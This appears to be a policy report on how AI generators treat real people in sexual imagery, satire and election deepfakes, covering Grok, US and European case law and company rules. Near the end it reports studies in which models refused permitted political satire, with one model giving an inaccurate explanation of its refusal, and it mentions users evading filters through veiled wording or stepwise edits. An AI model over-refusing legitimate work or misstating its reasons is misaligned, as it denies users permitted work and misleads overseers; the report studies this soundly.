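In June WIRED found sexualised fakes of famous women still on Grok's image platform, including some of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Users had got round the filters with veiled descriptions, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a summary of the investigation. Canada's privacy commissioner had also preliminarily found that xAI might have broken federal privacy law by not building in adequate safeguards from the start.

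The lawsuits that followed blamed different parties. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that xAI sued a man in July who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. In November two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies. Their central allegation was that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). Both complaints can be right, because a user who asks for such an image and a company that builds a tool to supply it both contribute to the wrong.

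### What the laws require

The American Take It Down Act and the European Union's ban both depend on consent, but each adds further conditions. Neither requires anyone to be deceived.

Under the American Act, publishing a synthetic image of an adult is a crime only if the image is intimate, which roughly means that it shows nudity or sexual conduct, and a reasonable person would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". The publisher must also have acted without the person's consent and either intended or caused harm. The Act excludes matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting.

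The realism requirement concerns how the picture looks, not whether it deceives anyone, so a realistic fake can meet it even if the audience knows it is fake. The labelled sexual image therefore probably falls under the Act if publishing it harms the woman. The definition does not mention labels, and a defendant might argue that a large "FAKE" stamp across the picture makes it distinguishable from a real one. But accepting that argument would let people avoid the law by stamping every image, which would defeat much of its purpose.

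The European ban also covers only realistic material, but it reaches an AI system used to make the private sexual image.

| | American crime | European ban |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone be deceived? | No | No |
| Does consent make it lawful? | Yes | Yes, if explicit |
| Must the image look real? | Yes | Yes |
| Must someone publish it? | Yes | No |

Neither law covers an explicit drawing of a colleague in an obvious cartoon style, even if everyone at the office recognises the person. Lawmakers have good reasons to keep criminal law away from drawings, since caricature has a long history and prosecutors make mistakes. A company's rules for its own software don't threaten anyone with prison, so they can also prohibit explicit cartoons of real people.

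It is too early to know how much the laws will achieve. Fontana and colleagues cite Cuevas and Ribeiro, who found that a new American regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people make these images. They also describe a 2024 audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues. X removed none of the images the auditors reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but it quickly removed images they reported as copyright violations. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline should help close the gap between how X handles the two kinds of report.

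### Bikinis, poses and small edits

Most rules on intimate imagery work best for nudity, but many of the requests that Fontana and colleagues studied were for something less explicit. About 60% involved making clothes more revealing, 42% involved removing clothes or otherwise increasing nudity, and 20% involved changing the pose or camera angle. (The categories overlap.) One user wanted the top two buttons of a shirt undone. Others asked for wet skin, a transparent dress or a larger bottom.

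Three annotators who checked a sample of 200 conversations sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate, or whether an edit had made it more so. They agreed substantially overall, but they were researchers working from shared instructions, so ordinary users reading a one-line policy will disagree more.

It would be better for the company to compare an edited picture with the one the person chose to publish than to list forbidden garments. If the edit makes the person look more sexually exposed or available, the company should require their consent. A competitive swimmer photographed in a swimsuit isn't harmed if someone changes the colour of the pool, but a newsreader may reasonably object to a picture that swaps her jacket for the same swimsuit. This rule covers edits that add transparent dresses or suggestive poses without banning beach photographs.

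The filter has to compare each edit with the original picture. If it compares each edit only with the one before it, a user can undress the person in small steps. For this reason, Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that consider the whole conversation. The test is harder to apply when a user types a celebrity's name without uploading a picture, because there is no original. In that case, a company could refuse to sexualise real people, which would deny users very little of value.

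The user's purpose in making a picture matters morally but is harder for a company to act on. Brigham's respondents disliked even a video of themselves playing a sport if a stranger had made it for sexual pleasure. One found it "really creepy". Yet a filter would classify it as an ordinary sports video. Refusing all such videos because a few users have sexual motives would prevent far more harmless uses than harmful ones.

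Some sexualised pictures are also jokes. Fontana and colleagues counted as intimate imagery a request to put Donald Trump in a gothic bunny costume with a revealing bodysuit and thigh-high boots. Most viewers would probably see the picture as mocking a president rather than treating his body as material for their pleasure. An explicit pose would change that, so costume alone is a poor guide to how a picture treats the person in it.

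In August 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's internal standards for generative AI, which Meta confirmed were authentic. Under these standards, Meta's image generator was to refuse requests for Taylor Swift completely naked. If a user asked for her topless with her hands over her breasts, it could instead show her holding an enormous fish. The substitute is harmless, but it still depicts Swift without her permission. Meta evidently objected to the sexual content and saw no general need for her consent. Replacing the picture with a joke also hides the reason for the refusal from the user, who may try a different wording.

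### Erotic prose and bans on everything explicit

Written erotica about real people falls outside the main focus of both laws, which is realistic images. The American Act covers only visual depictions, so a man who has a chatbot write an explicit story about a colleague does not commit this crime, even if he publishes it. Brigham's respondent who mentioned written fantasies seemed to think people must put up with them, and many readers will also feel that prose is closer to imagination than video is.

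The difference between sexual stories and sexual pictures affects how serious the wrong is more than whether there is one. A story cannot look like a recording, and readers have to supply the images themselves. It can still use a named woman as sexual material regardless of her wishes, and if it circulates at work, her colleagues will know whom it is about. The reasons for requiring consent to sexual pictures therefore apply to these stories too. A company has less reason to worry about a passing mention of a politician's affair in a satirical sketch, where sex is part of a comment on what the politician did.

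Companies that ban all sexually explicit content, as Anthropic and Google do, can refuse such stories without deciding any of this. The approach is simple to enforce and protects real people from the worst images, but the company may never have worked out what it owes them. A ban on pornography doesn't obviously cover the newsreader in a swimsuit, because the picture isn't pornographic. And if the company later allows erotica for adults, real people lose the ban's protection unless a separate rule covers them.

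xAI had already made that choice. Musk has said that Grok may allow nudity of the kind found in R-rated films, according to InternetUA. That is a defensible policy for invented characters, who have no wishes to override. Once a company permits it, though, its filters can no longer refuse a picture just because it is sexual. They have to recognise that the person in it is real, and then find out whether that person agreed.

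## Satire and parody

Requiring consent makes sense for sexual images but not for satire, because few people would agree to be ridiculed. Satire criticises people or institutions by making them look ridiculous, usually through exaggeration or irony. Parody imitates the recognisable style of a work or a person for comic effect. The two often go together, as when a comedian mimics a president's voice to mock the president's policies.

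A prime minister would certainly not consent to being drawn as a wailing baby in a nappy, so a rule based only on consent would forbid the cartoon. A rule based only on degradation would also forbid it. Most people in democracies think the cartoon must be allowed, so they have to reject the idea that either ground alone determines what a company should restrict.

### Hustler v. Falwell

The leading American case arose from a fake advertisement for the liqueur Campari that the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed in November 1983. Real Campari advertisements were interviews in which celebrities described their "first time", which turned out to mean their first taste of the drink. *Hustler* copied the layout and added the name and photograph of Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator. In the invented interview, Falwell described his first time as drunken sex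 with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine was parodying Campari's advertisements to satirise Falwell.

Falwell later testified that he had never been so angry and "felt like weeping", according to Famous Trials. He sued the magazine and its publisher, Larry Flynt. The Supreme Court's 1988 opinion, which Justia reproduces, describes what happened to his three main claims:

1. The trial judge rejected the claim for invasion of privacy without leaving it to the jury.
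2. The jury rejected the libel claim because readers could not reasonably have understood the advertisement as describing real events. The story was absurd, small print at the bottom said "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously", and the table of contents listed it as fiction.
3. The jury accepted the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct but not a falsehood. It awarded Falwell $100,000 in compensation, plus $50,000 in punitive damages from the magazine and the same from Flynt.

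The Supreme Court overturned the award without dissent. Falwell had argued that people who use outrageous material to hurt someone intentionally should pay for the distress, whether or not the material states a fact. The Court accepted that the law can usually punish such behaviour, but not in debates about public figures, where cartoonists often mean to hurt. Its main example was Thomas Nast's nineteenth-century cartoons attacking New York's corrupt "Boss" Tweed, which the opinion calls a "graphic vendetta". Tweed could have sued Nast if intent to injure were enough for liability.

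Falwell replied that the advertisement was far more outrageous than a traditional cartoon. The Court more or less agreed, and said that public debate would probably suffer little if a principled standard could separate the two. But it doubted that one existed. Jurors asked to judge whether a parody is outrageous may punish tastes or opinions they dislike. The Court therefore held that public figures cannot recover damages for distress caused by such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

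Falwell's injury was to his dignity, but the Court made his claim depend on falsehood. In this report's terms, it accepted deception as a ground for liability and rejected degradation. The ruling limits what American courts may punish, so an AI company may still refuse to produce a parody that the law protects. But the Court's argument that judgments of outrageousness are subjective applies to companies too. A reviewer deciding whether a picture of a politician is "humiliating" will be tempted to be more lenient with jokes about the party they oppose.

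### A closer decision in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights has no equivalent of the *Falwell* rule. It weighs freedom of expression against the right to private life, which includes reputation, and either right can prevail.

In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), an artists' association in Vienna had exhibited Otto Mühl's painting *Apocalypse*, which showed Mother Teresa, a cardinal and several politicians in sexual positions. Mühl had painted the naked bodies but used enlarged newspaper photographs for the faces. One of the politicians, Walter Meischberger of the right-wing Freedom Party, obtained an order banning the association from exhibiting the painting.

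The European court decided by four votes to three that the ban violated the association's freedom of expression. The majority called the painting a caricature and held that satire, by exaggerating and distorting reality, "naturally aims to provoke and agitate". It thought nobody would read the scene as information about Meischberger's private life, and that the painting might be a counter-attack on a party whose members had criticised Mühl's work. The majority also gave weight to facts that had little to do with satire, such as that the ban had no limit in time or place. Two of the dissenters objected that the painting treated Meischberger as a mere object, which is essentially the complaint of the woman in the labelled sexual image.

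Courts have sometimes put dignity ahead of satire. In 1987 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the conviction of a cartoonist who had drawn Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria, as a pig copulating with another pig dressed in a judge's robes. The court accepted that politicians must put up with caricature, but held that these drawings attacked the core of Strauss's dignity as a human being.

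The European approach lets courts weigh an injury that does not count under *Falwell*, but its outcomes are hard to predict. If seven judges with months to consider one painting split four to three, a company's filters will not apply the same balancing test consistently to millions of requests.

### Story and Jenkins on satire

Story and Jenkins propose a right against tampering with someone's social identity, which seems to rule out satire. Silly deepfakes, such as one that puts Jim Carrey's face into a dull scene from *Spider-Man*, don't violate this right because they have no social significance. That exemption doesn't cover satire, since satirists want to change how people see the target.

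The theory can still permit satire because a weightier reason can justify the tampering, and the public's interest in criticising a prime minister is plausibly such a reason. Story and Jenkins also acknowledge that a representation can be accurate in one respect and inaccurate in another. A cartoon of a prime minister in a nappy is inaccurate about clothing, but it may well be accurate about what matters, which is that the prime minister throws tantrums.

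The second defence is better, because the first leaves the prime minister with a genuine complaint that the public interest outweighs, like that of a homeowner whose door firefighters break down. A cartoonist who mocks a prime minister's conduct doesn't seem to owe any apology or compensation, because the cartoonist withholds only esteem. Kirkpatrick's allowance for crude caricature doesn't depend on any such weighing either.

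### Whether satire needs a label

*Hustler*'s lawyers insisted on the disclaimer, according to Famous Trials, but it was in small print, so it probably did little damage to the joke. A California law on election deepfakes required a notice at least as large as any other text in the picture. On a fake advertisement, that would make the disclaimer as prominent as the headline. Parody of this kind works by making the reader take it for the real thing for a second or two, which a large notice prevents.

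The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, argues that the law does not require a label on obvious satire. The requirement covers only materially deceptive content, and content isn't deceptive if a reasonable person would see it is satire. Its main example is *New Times v. Isaacks*, a 2004 Texas case. Officials had arrested a 13-year-old and detained him for five days over a violent Halloween story he wrote for school. A Dallas newspaper then ran an unlabelled spoof in which the authorities arrest a six-year-old over a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. Some readers believed it, and the judge and prosecutor named in the article sued. The Texas Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper because a reasonable reader, as opposed to the most gullible one, would have noticed the absurdity.

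That standard works best when readers see the whole piece where its author published it. The Texas article ran for many paragraphs and became steadily more ridiculous. Someone who sees eight seconds of an AI-made video in a stranger's feed has far fewer clues that it is satire. The satirist can't control this, since whoever reposts the clip may cut the punchline.

A cartoon still looks like a cartoon after someone crops it or strips its caption. Some realistic pictures also remain obvious satire, such as one of a prime minister with the body of a baby, because the absurd part is also the main part. Labels add almost nothing to these pictures, but they matter for realistic satire that would look genuine if someone removed the caption or the last few seconds. A company could reasonably require a visible mark inside that kind of image or video. A mark in one corner would spoil fewer jokes than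 a banner across the top, but the experiments on warnings suggest that it would also fail more often.

Even viewers who accept a label may think less of the politician afterwards, but for satire this is not necessarily a harm. If a video exaggerates a minister's real broken promise and makes viewers angrier about it, the satire has persuaded them of something true. But if it shows the minister taking a bribe that nobody has reason to suspect, some viewers will go on half-believing in the bribe. A label is therefore more adequate for satire that exaggerates something the target did than for satire that invents an offence.

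### Private people and people with little power

The *Falwell* rule covers public officials and public figures. The Court reasoned that such people shape events that concern everyone, and that citizens must be free to criticise them. Neither reason applies to a schoolteacher whom pupils have drawn as a wailing baby. The drawing deceives nobody, but passing it round for weeks is bullying, even if the pupils call it satire.

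Public figures can also usually defend themselves. A prime minister who dislikes a cartoon can answer it on television that evening. This is less often true of minor politicians, who hold public office but may have no staff and little access to the press.

*AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a September 2026 ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, concerned a realistic fake video posted by a Facebook user. In the video, a Labour councillor in Scotland welcomes refugees "even if they rape our women". The councillor reported it, but Meta left it up without human review. When the Board took up the case, Meta still thought that the video broke no rule and didn't merit an AI label.

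The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech against refugees. It found that Meta's harassment rules would not have required removal, because an elected official is a public figure and gets less protection than a private person. But it also observed that local politicians often lack the resources to respond to deepfakes. If the video had not been hate speech, most members would have wanted a "High Risk" AI label, some would have preferred a milder label, and others would have removed the video as misinformation.

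The video's maker could defend it as satire that exaggerated the councillor's sympathy for refugees. That defence is weak because the clip gave viewers little reason to doubt that she had spoken the words. A cartoon of her holding open the gates of a city while an army marched in would have been just as unfair to her views, but she would have had no good grounds for having it removed. Her lack of power is a reason to act faster when a fake misleads people about her, but not a reason to shield her record in office from ridicule.

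Judging a picture by what it comments on makes more sense than sorting people into public and private. A teacher who makes a widely reported speech demanding that the town library burn certain books has invited mockery of the speech, but not of their weight or marriage. Likewise, a picture can fairly mock a prime minister's conduct in office, but one that ridicules the prime minister's disabled child is not satire of the government.

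AI companies usually can't investigate who a person is, but requests contain clues. A user who names a head of government and mentions a budget is probably making a political joke. That is unlikely when a user uploads a photograph of an unknown teenager and asks the software to make her look disgusting, and the company loses little by refusing.

### Sexual satire of politicians

*Falwell* protected a crude joke about incest, but it may not protect every sexual joke about a public figure. The advertisement described sex in words, next to an ordinary photograph of Falwell's face, and did not show him having sex. Mühl's painting did show sex and used real photographs of faces, but the painted bodies made it obvious that no camera had recorded the scene.

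American laws against sexual deepfakes mostly leave satire and parody alone. According to a review in Jotwell, the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel finds that these laws target uses of a person's identity that are both pornographic and realistic. He thinks they redress the same injury as the tort of appropriation, but only when the use is highly offensive, a limit that comes from the tort of false light. These laws don't cover a crude drawing of a senator in bed with a lobbyist, because it isn't realistic. They may cover a lifelike explicit video of the same scene, though a satirist could try to invoke the Take It Down Act's exception for matters of public concern.

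An AI company should not accept satire as an excuse for realistic explicit images of real people. A satirist can criticize a senator for being too close to lobbyists with a drawing, a poem or a picture of the senator and a lobbyist sharing a bed in pyjamas. Making the picture explicit and lifelike adds very little to the criticism, and it gives everyone else a sexual image of someone who never agreed to it. If the company accepted the excuse, anyone who wanted such an image of a congresswoman could get one by adding a political caption.

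This rule weakens some satire. Part of the shock of *Apocalypse* came from recognising the photographed faces, and a company that refused everything like it would be stricter than the European court. The loss is real but small, because artists have other tools, whereas making exceptions for art in a generator would require judging each user's artistic sincerity.

Drawings need a finer test, which is whether the sexual content comments on something the person has done. Cartoonists have often put two party leaders in bed together to mock a coalition, and the sex is a metaphor for the deal. If an explicit drawing of a minister refers to nothing the minister has done, its sexual content isn't a comment on anything. The Strauss cartoon is difficult because it did make a political point about Strauss's relations with the courts. A company could reasonably permit or refuse it.

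### The cartoon under four companies' rules

Suppose a user asks for a rough ink drawing of the prime minister as a baby. The user then asks for a photorealistic version, in which the adult prime minister sits howling on the steps of the official residence, wearing only a nappy. Most viewers would guess the photorealistic image was a joke, but some might think the prime minister had lost a bet or had a breakdown.

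| Company | Ink drawing | Photorealistic, no label | Would a clear label help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed, unless the user uploaded a photograph | Forbidden if it could pass as real | Yes, unless the user uploaded a photograph |
| Anthropic | Unclear, because of the ban on humiliating people | Forbidden if misleading, and otherwise unclear | Only against the charge of misleading people |
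| Google | Unclear, because of the ban on insults | Unclear, and forbidden if the user means to deceive | Only against the charge of deception |
| SpaceXSI | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden if people would believe it | Yes, unless the nappy counts as undressing |

OpenAI's usage policies handle the two cases most sensibly, because they distinguish the drawing from the realistic picture for a clear reason. But the company's service terms undermine that distinction when someone uploads a press photograph as a guide to the prime minister's face, because the consent rule for uploads applies even to an ink drawing.

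Under Anthropic's and Google's rules, realism matters less than one would expect, because a drawing can humiliate and insult a prime minister as much as a photorealistic picture can.

SpaceXSI's rules forbid "undressing" real people, which, read literally, covers even a picture of a prime minister wearing only a nappy. Cristina Guggeri's 2015 series of realistic pictures of world leaders on the toilet, which Story and Jenkins cite, would come close to breaking the same rule. Her pictures show some bare skin but aren't sexual, and their point is that powerful people have the same bodies as everyone else. A rule against sexualising people would allow them.

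### How AI models respond to requests for satire

Written rules are only a rough guide to which images an AI system will make. In spring 2025, soon after OpenAI began letting users depict public figures who had not opted out, a journalist asked ChatGPT for a cartoon of Donald Trump. GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* reports that ChatGPT refused, saying it couldn't create images of real people, "including public figures". Unless Trump had opted out, this refusal was stricter than OpenAI's policy.

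Bryxí (2026) complains in *AI-Dictatorship* that five models refused to draw Elon Musk with a damaged prefrontal cortex, a condition the column links to antisocial personality disorder. The complaint rests on a single prompt, and it is a poor test of satire because a picture of a damaged brain could look like a medical claim about Musk. The column accepts that he very likely doesn't have the disorder.

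Tests of realistic images suggest that some companies' filters respond more to the person's name than to the risk of deception. In a NewsGuard test reported by SpaceDaily, three image generators were asked for photographs of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with five politicians. Grok produced all five. Google's Gemini declined to show Donald Trump but made pictures of others, although a fake photograph of Emmanuel Macron with Epstein is just as deceptive as one of Trump. Grok was also the most permissive generator in the Tow Center's test with protest scenes, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

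The largest test, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), used text. In March 2026, researchers gave ten models the same requests, including "Write a limerick satirizing" a given leader or institution and a request for a critical protest flyer. The requests covered five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities and five that don't. The researchers repeated each request five times and counted a limerick with nothing negative in it as a refusal.

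The models refused 14% of requests about the permissive countries and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, so the figures for satire alone would be lower. The researchers had switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters, so an ordinary app may refuse more. Most models refused nearly all requests for satire that depicted or endorsed violence, though Grok 4 Fast wrote a violent limerick 35% of the time.

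Refusal rates varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast never refused a non-violent limerick or a flyer, while a Claude Sonnet model refused 16% of those requests for the permissive countries and 59% for the restrictive ones. When Claude declined a flyer about Turkey's president, it replied that it couldn't target any political figure "regardless of country", but it wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles every time. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused. It could not determine the cause of the pattern, though training data and deliberate caution about users' safety are both possible.

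Whatever the cause, none of the three grounds can justify the pattern. A limerick about the king of Thailand is no more deceptive than one about King Charles, neither king has consented, and the mockery can be equally mild. The difference is that Thailand punishes insults to its king under a *lèse-majesté* law, which protects his rank. Gemini 3 Pro cited that law when it refused to write a flyer criticising him, although the researchers had sent the request from Australia.

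## Political imagery

Voters judge politicians partly by what they see of them, so a convincing fake can mislead many people just before they vote. If misleading voters is the main harm, the flattering fake photograph is worse than the humiliating cartoon. The photograph gives voters a false reason to re-elect the senator, while the cartoon only expresses an opinion of the prime minister. Politicians usually consider the cartoon worse, since few people object to being shown as kind. Some of the election laws they have written protect candidates' reputations better than they protect voters.

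The photograph also harms the senator's opponent, who loses any votes it wins for her. The opponent can't sue for defamation, because the picture isn't about the opponent. A rule that relied on the senator's consent would leave the decision to the person who benefits from the fake.

The fake video of the minister's real words is harder to judge because the quotations are all accurate. American campaigns have already made similar videos.

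### Chuck Schumer's real words

On October 17, 2025, during a federal government shutdown, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee posted a 30-second attack ad on X and YouTube. It shows an AI-made version of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, grinning and repeating "Every day gets better for us", according to WUFT's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025). Schumer had said this to Punchbowl News in a print interview, and WBUR's *Inside the current and future use of AI in political ads* (2025) notes that no footage of the remark existed.

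The committee put a small "AI generated" tag, which NOTUS described as a watermark, in the bottom right corner of the video. Many people criticised the video anyway. A committee representative replied that "AI is here and not going anywhere", defending the technology more than the ad.

Gizmodo's *A GOP Account Posted a Chuck Schumer Deepfake* argues that a video counts as a deepfake even if the words are the politician's own. That seems right, because Schumer never said the words on camera, let alone repeatedly and with a grin. The remark suggested that a longer shutdown would help the Democrats politically (Newsday, 2025). The grin matters most because it makes Schumer seem gleeful about this in the ad, whereas a reader of the interview can't tell whether he spoke gleefully or wearily.

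In March 2026 Senate Republicans used the same technique against James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), filed in a California case by two groups that oppose speech restrictions, defends videos of this kind. The groups argue that if a candidate wrote the words, showing the candidate speaking them is only a technical falsehood and the message is still substantially true.

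This defence is weaker than it looks. If viewers would think the same of Schumer after reading his words on a plain background, the fake footage added nothing to the argument. If the video would make them think worse of him, the difference comes from the grin, the tone and the repetition, all of which the committee invented. A defender could reply that a video attracts people who would scroll past a printed quotation, and that attracting attention isn't deceptive. But an actor reading the quotation aloud would also attract attention, without giving anyone a false idea of how Schumer said it.

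The minister's clip is more innocent, because the minister appears to read a whole statement aloud in an ordinary way. Viewers learn the minister's position correctly, and they learn little from the delivery unless they have doubts about the minister's health. FIRE and TechFreedom's argument works better for that clip than for the Schumer ad.

The ad label's wording was a problem as well as its size, because "AI generated" doesn't show viewers which part is fake. Some may miss the label and take the video for a recording. Others may notice it and conclude that Schumer never said the words, which is also false. A notice such as "Real quotation from a print interview, AI-made video" would correct both mistakes. Generic labels are better suited to entirely invented scenes.

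### California's election deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad narrated by an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice. The voice says she was selected as "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video parody. Elon Musk reposted it, it got over 100 million views, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said it should be illegal. Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes that September, and Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page about the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

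| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to obey it | People who distributed deceptive election content | Online platforms with at least a million users in California |
| What it required | Not distributing the content | Removing or labelling the content after a report |
| Treatment of satire | Allowed with a prescribed notice | Exempt |
| Who could sue | The government and anyone who received the content | Candidates, officials and government lawyers |
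| Why the district court blocked it | It violated the right to free speech | It conflicted with a federal law on internet services |

Both laws applied to content that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record, which is a sensible test for deception. But a fake of a candidate also had to be reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The flattering fake photograph therefore fell outside both laws, even though it misleads voters. The humiliating cartoon also fell outside them, because nobody would mistake it for a record. A clip like the minister's could fall under either law if the accurate words were damaging. FIRE and TechFreedom object that AB 2655 would have made platforms remove ads like the one about Talarico.

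Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. In his final ruling in August 2025, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. One example in the ruling was a set of calls that appeared to come from Joe Biden and urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. The calls did little to Biden's reputation, but anyone who believed them could have missed the chance to vote.

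The law failed because it restricted far more speech than that interest required. It also punished fakes that hurt candidates while leaving flattering ones alone, which the court treated as viewpoint discrimination. An AI company isn't bound by the First Amendment, but it would show the same bias if it refused only fakes that make politicians look bad.

The court also considered the standard of harm to a candidate's prospects too vague. It imagined a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might please the candidate's supporters and alienate other voters, so nobody could say in advance whether it would do harm. At the hearing, California's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video. A company's reviewers would be no better at predicting votes, but they could more easily judge whether a picture looks like a record of a real event.

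### What the court said about compulsory labels

AB 2839 allowed satire only if it carried a notice that it had been manipulated. The court found that a notice of the required size would fill the whole screen in many videos, and concluded that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

California suggested that the court could strike out the size requirement and keep the rest of the labelling rule. The court refused because the remaining rule would single out satire, requiring labels on jokes but not on more harmful fakes made to deceive voters.

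In this ruling, the court objected to a huge notice and to a rule aimed at comedians, so it did not have to decide whether a modest compulsory label on all deceptive election content would be lawful. A law requiring such a label would still face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free-speech law, because it would force people to say something. A company has more freedom to mark its own tool's output, and it can use a more visible mark on a realistic scene than on a drawing.

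The court suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could forbid lies about when, where and how to vote, or allow only candidates who had actually suffered harm to sue. The first would protect voters from the clearest kind of deception. The second would make the law more like defamation law, but the voters whose deception was supposed to justify the law could not sue.

### The second law and the appeal

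AB 2655 failed for a different reason. The same court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) held that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The order stopped California from enforcing the law against X and the video platform Rumble. In the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), California then agreed not to enforce it against other online services, including Facebook and YouTube. That agreement ends if an appeals court overturns the judgment.

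In January 2026, California's attorney general asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. X and the other challengers filed their replies in March. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's timeline lists no decision.

Even a final victory for the platforms would not settle whether Section 230 protects AI companies. The law shields a service from liability for content that someone else provided. A platform that hosts a user's video clearly qualifies, but a company whose software generated the video has a weaker claim that someone else provided it.

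A Hawaii law covered voters more directly. It forbade recklessly distributing deceptive ads that risked harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). An ad with the flattering fake photograph could have met the second condition. A federal judge held the law unconstitutional in January 2026, in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

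Shapanka points out in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that campaigns went into the midterms with no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states. OpenAI supports a federal bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made content about federal candidates. Because the bill covers only knowing distribution, it would not apply to someone who reposts a fake in good faith.

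### Whether political deepfakes change minds

FIRE and TechFreedom argue that California had no real problem to solve because no evidence suggests deepfakes have meaningfully affected American elections. They cite Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who analyzed 78 election deepfakes and wrote in their title that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". They also cite a review that found misinformation and political ads in general to be only slightly persuasive. The district court instead accepted the view of California's expert that political deepfakes can influence how people vote and whether they trust the result.

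Experiments usually test only whether a fake changes what viewers think of the person in it. Two of the studies on deceptive harm found that it does, in one case even among viewers who suspected a fake. However, an expert for Kohls and the other challengers reported that the effects of deepfakes tend to be small or statistically insignificant compared with those of false text. California's expert acknowledged that research on viewers is limited.

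A fake can hurt a candidate's standing without visibly affecting an election. Suppose a fake reaches 5% of voters and one in fifty of them stops supporting the candidate as a result. The candidate's vote share then falls by 0.1 percentage points. A change that small could decide a very close race, but no study of the results could separate it from the effects of everything else in the campaign. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that fakes are harmless, though it counts against predictions that they will routinely swing elections.

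The comparison with text is another reason for a company not to refuse fake videos if its AI will write equally false news stories. The exception is a fake that voters would treat as proof, such as a recording of a candidate taking a bribe, because a written story about the bribe would normally need supporting evidence.

FIRE and TechFreedom prefer to answer false speech with more speech, and politicians are better placed than most people to do so. But replying takes time, and both groups accept that corrections work less well just before a vote. They still object that California's 120-day ban on deceptive content began far too early. A legislature can shorten the period, but a deadline is less useful to an AI company because a user can generate a fake in June and post it on the eve of a November election.

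### Why OpenAI and Anthropic chose different rules

OpenAI's ban on political campaigning is narrower than its usage policies suggest. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that the ban covers "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT to draft a speech for a person to deliver, think up slogans or prepare internal briefings. They may not use it to mass-produce campaign posts or emails, or to decide which voters should get which message. Tailored messages are still banned if a person checks them before they are sent. One honest poster of a senator is probably allowed, but a set of posters adapted for every district is not.

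OpenAI's stated reason for the ban is to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. This reason concerns neither deception nor dignity. In 2025 the company placed the ban under the heading "Empower people", explaining that people should be able to make decisions about their lives and communities. Thousands of tailored messages could make such decisions harder even if every message were true.

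OpenAI probably has a practical reason for the rule too. It can't check most factual claims in a campaign message, but it can detect an account that produces thousands of messages. However, the rule treats honest and dishonest campaigns alike. It may also burden small campaigns more than large ones, which have enough staff to write the messages without AI. OpenAI has set no date or test for deciding when society has adapted, so a temporary measure could last indefinitely.

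Until 2025, Anthropic broadly prohibited campaign and lobbying content because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democratic processes. That year it narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive or disruptive, or that target voters. It said the old rule had also hindered legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. Its 2026 policy dropped the ban on targeting voters as well.

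The Schumer ad shows how the two approaches differ. If the committee had used OpenAI's tools to produce it as part of a wider campaign, it would have broken the rule on campaigning however clearly it was labelled. Under Anthropic's rules, the outcome would depend on whether a small tag in the corner adequately discloses that the footage is synthetic. Anthropic's approach deals better with honest political speech, but unlike OpenAI's, it requires judging whether each label is adequate.

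Neither company can rely on a cartoon style to make political content safe, because a cartoon that gives the wrong polling date misleads voters as effectively as a photograph would. OpenAI's generator now produces cartoons in place of realistic scenes, but OpenAI still forbids people to use them to interfere with an election.

### Does the candidate have a separate complaint?

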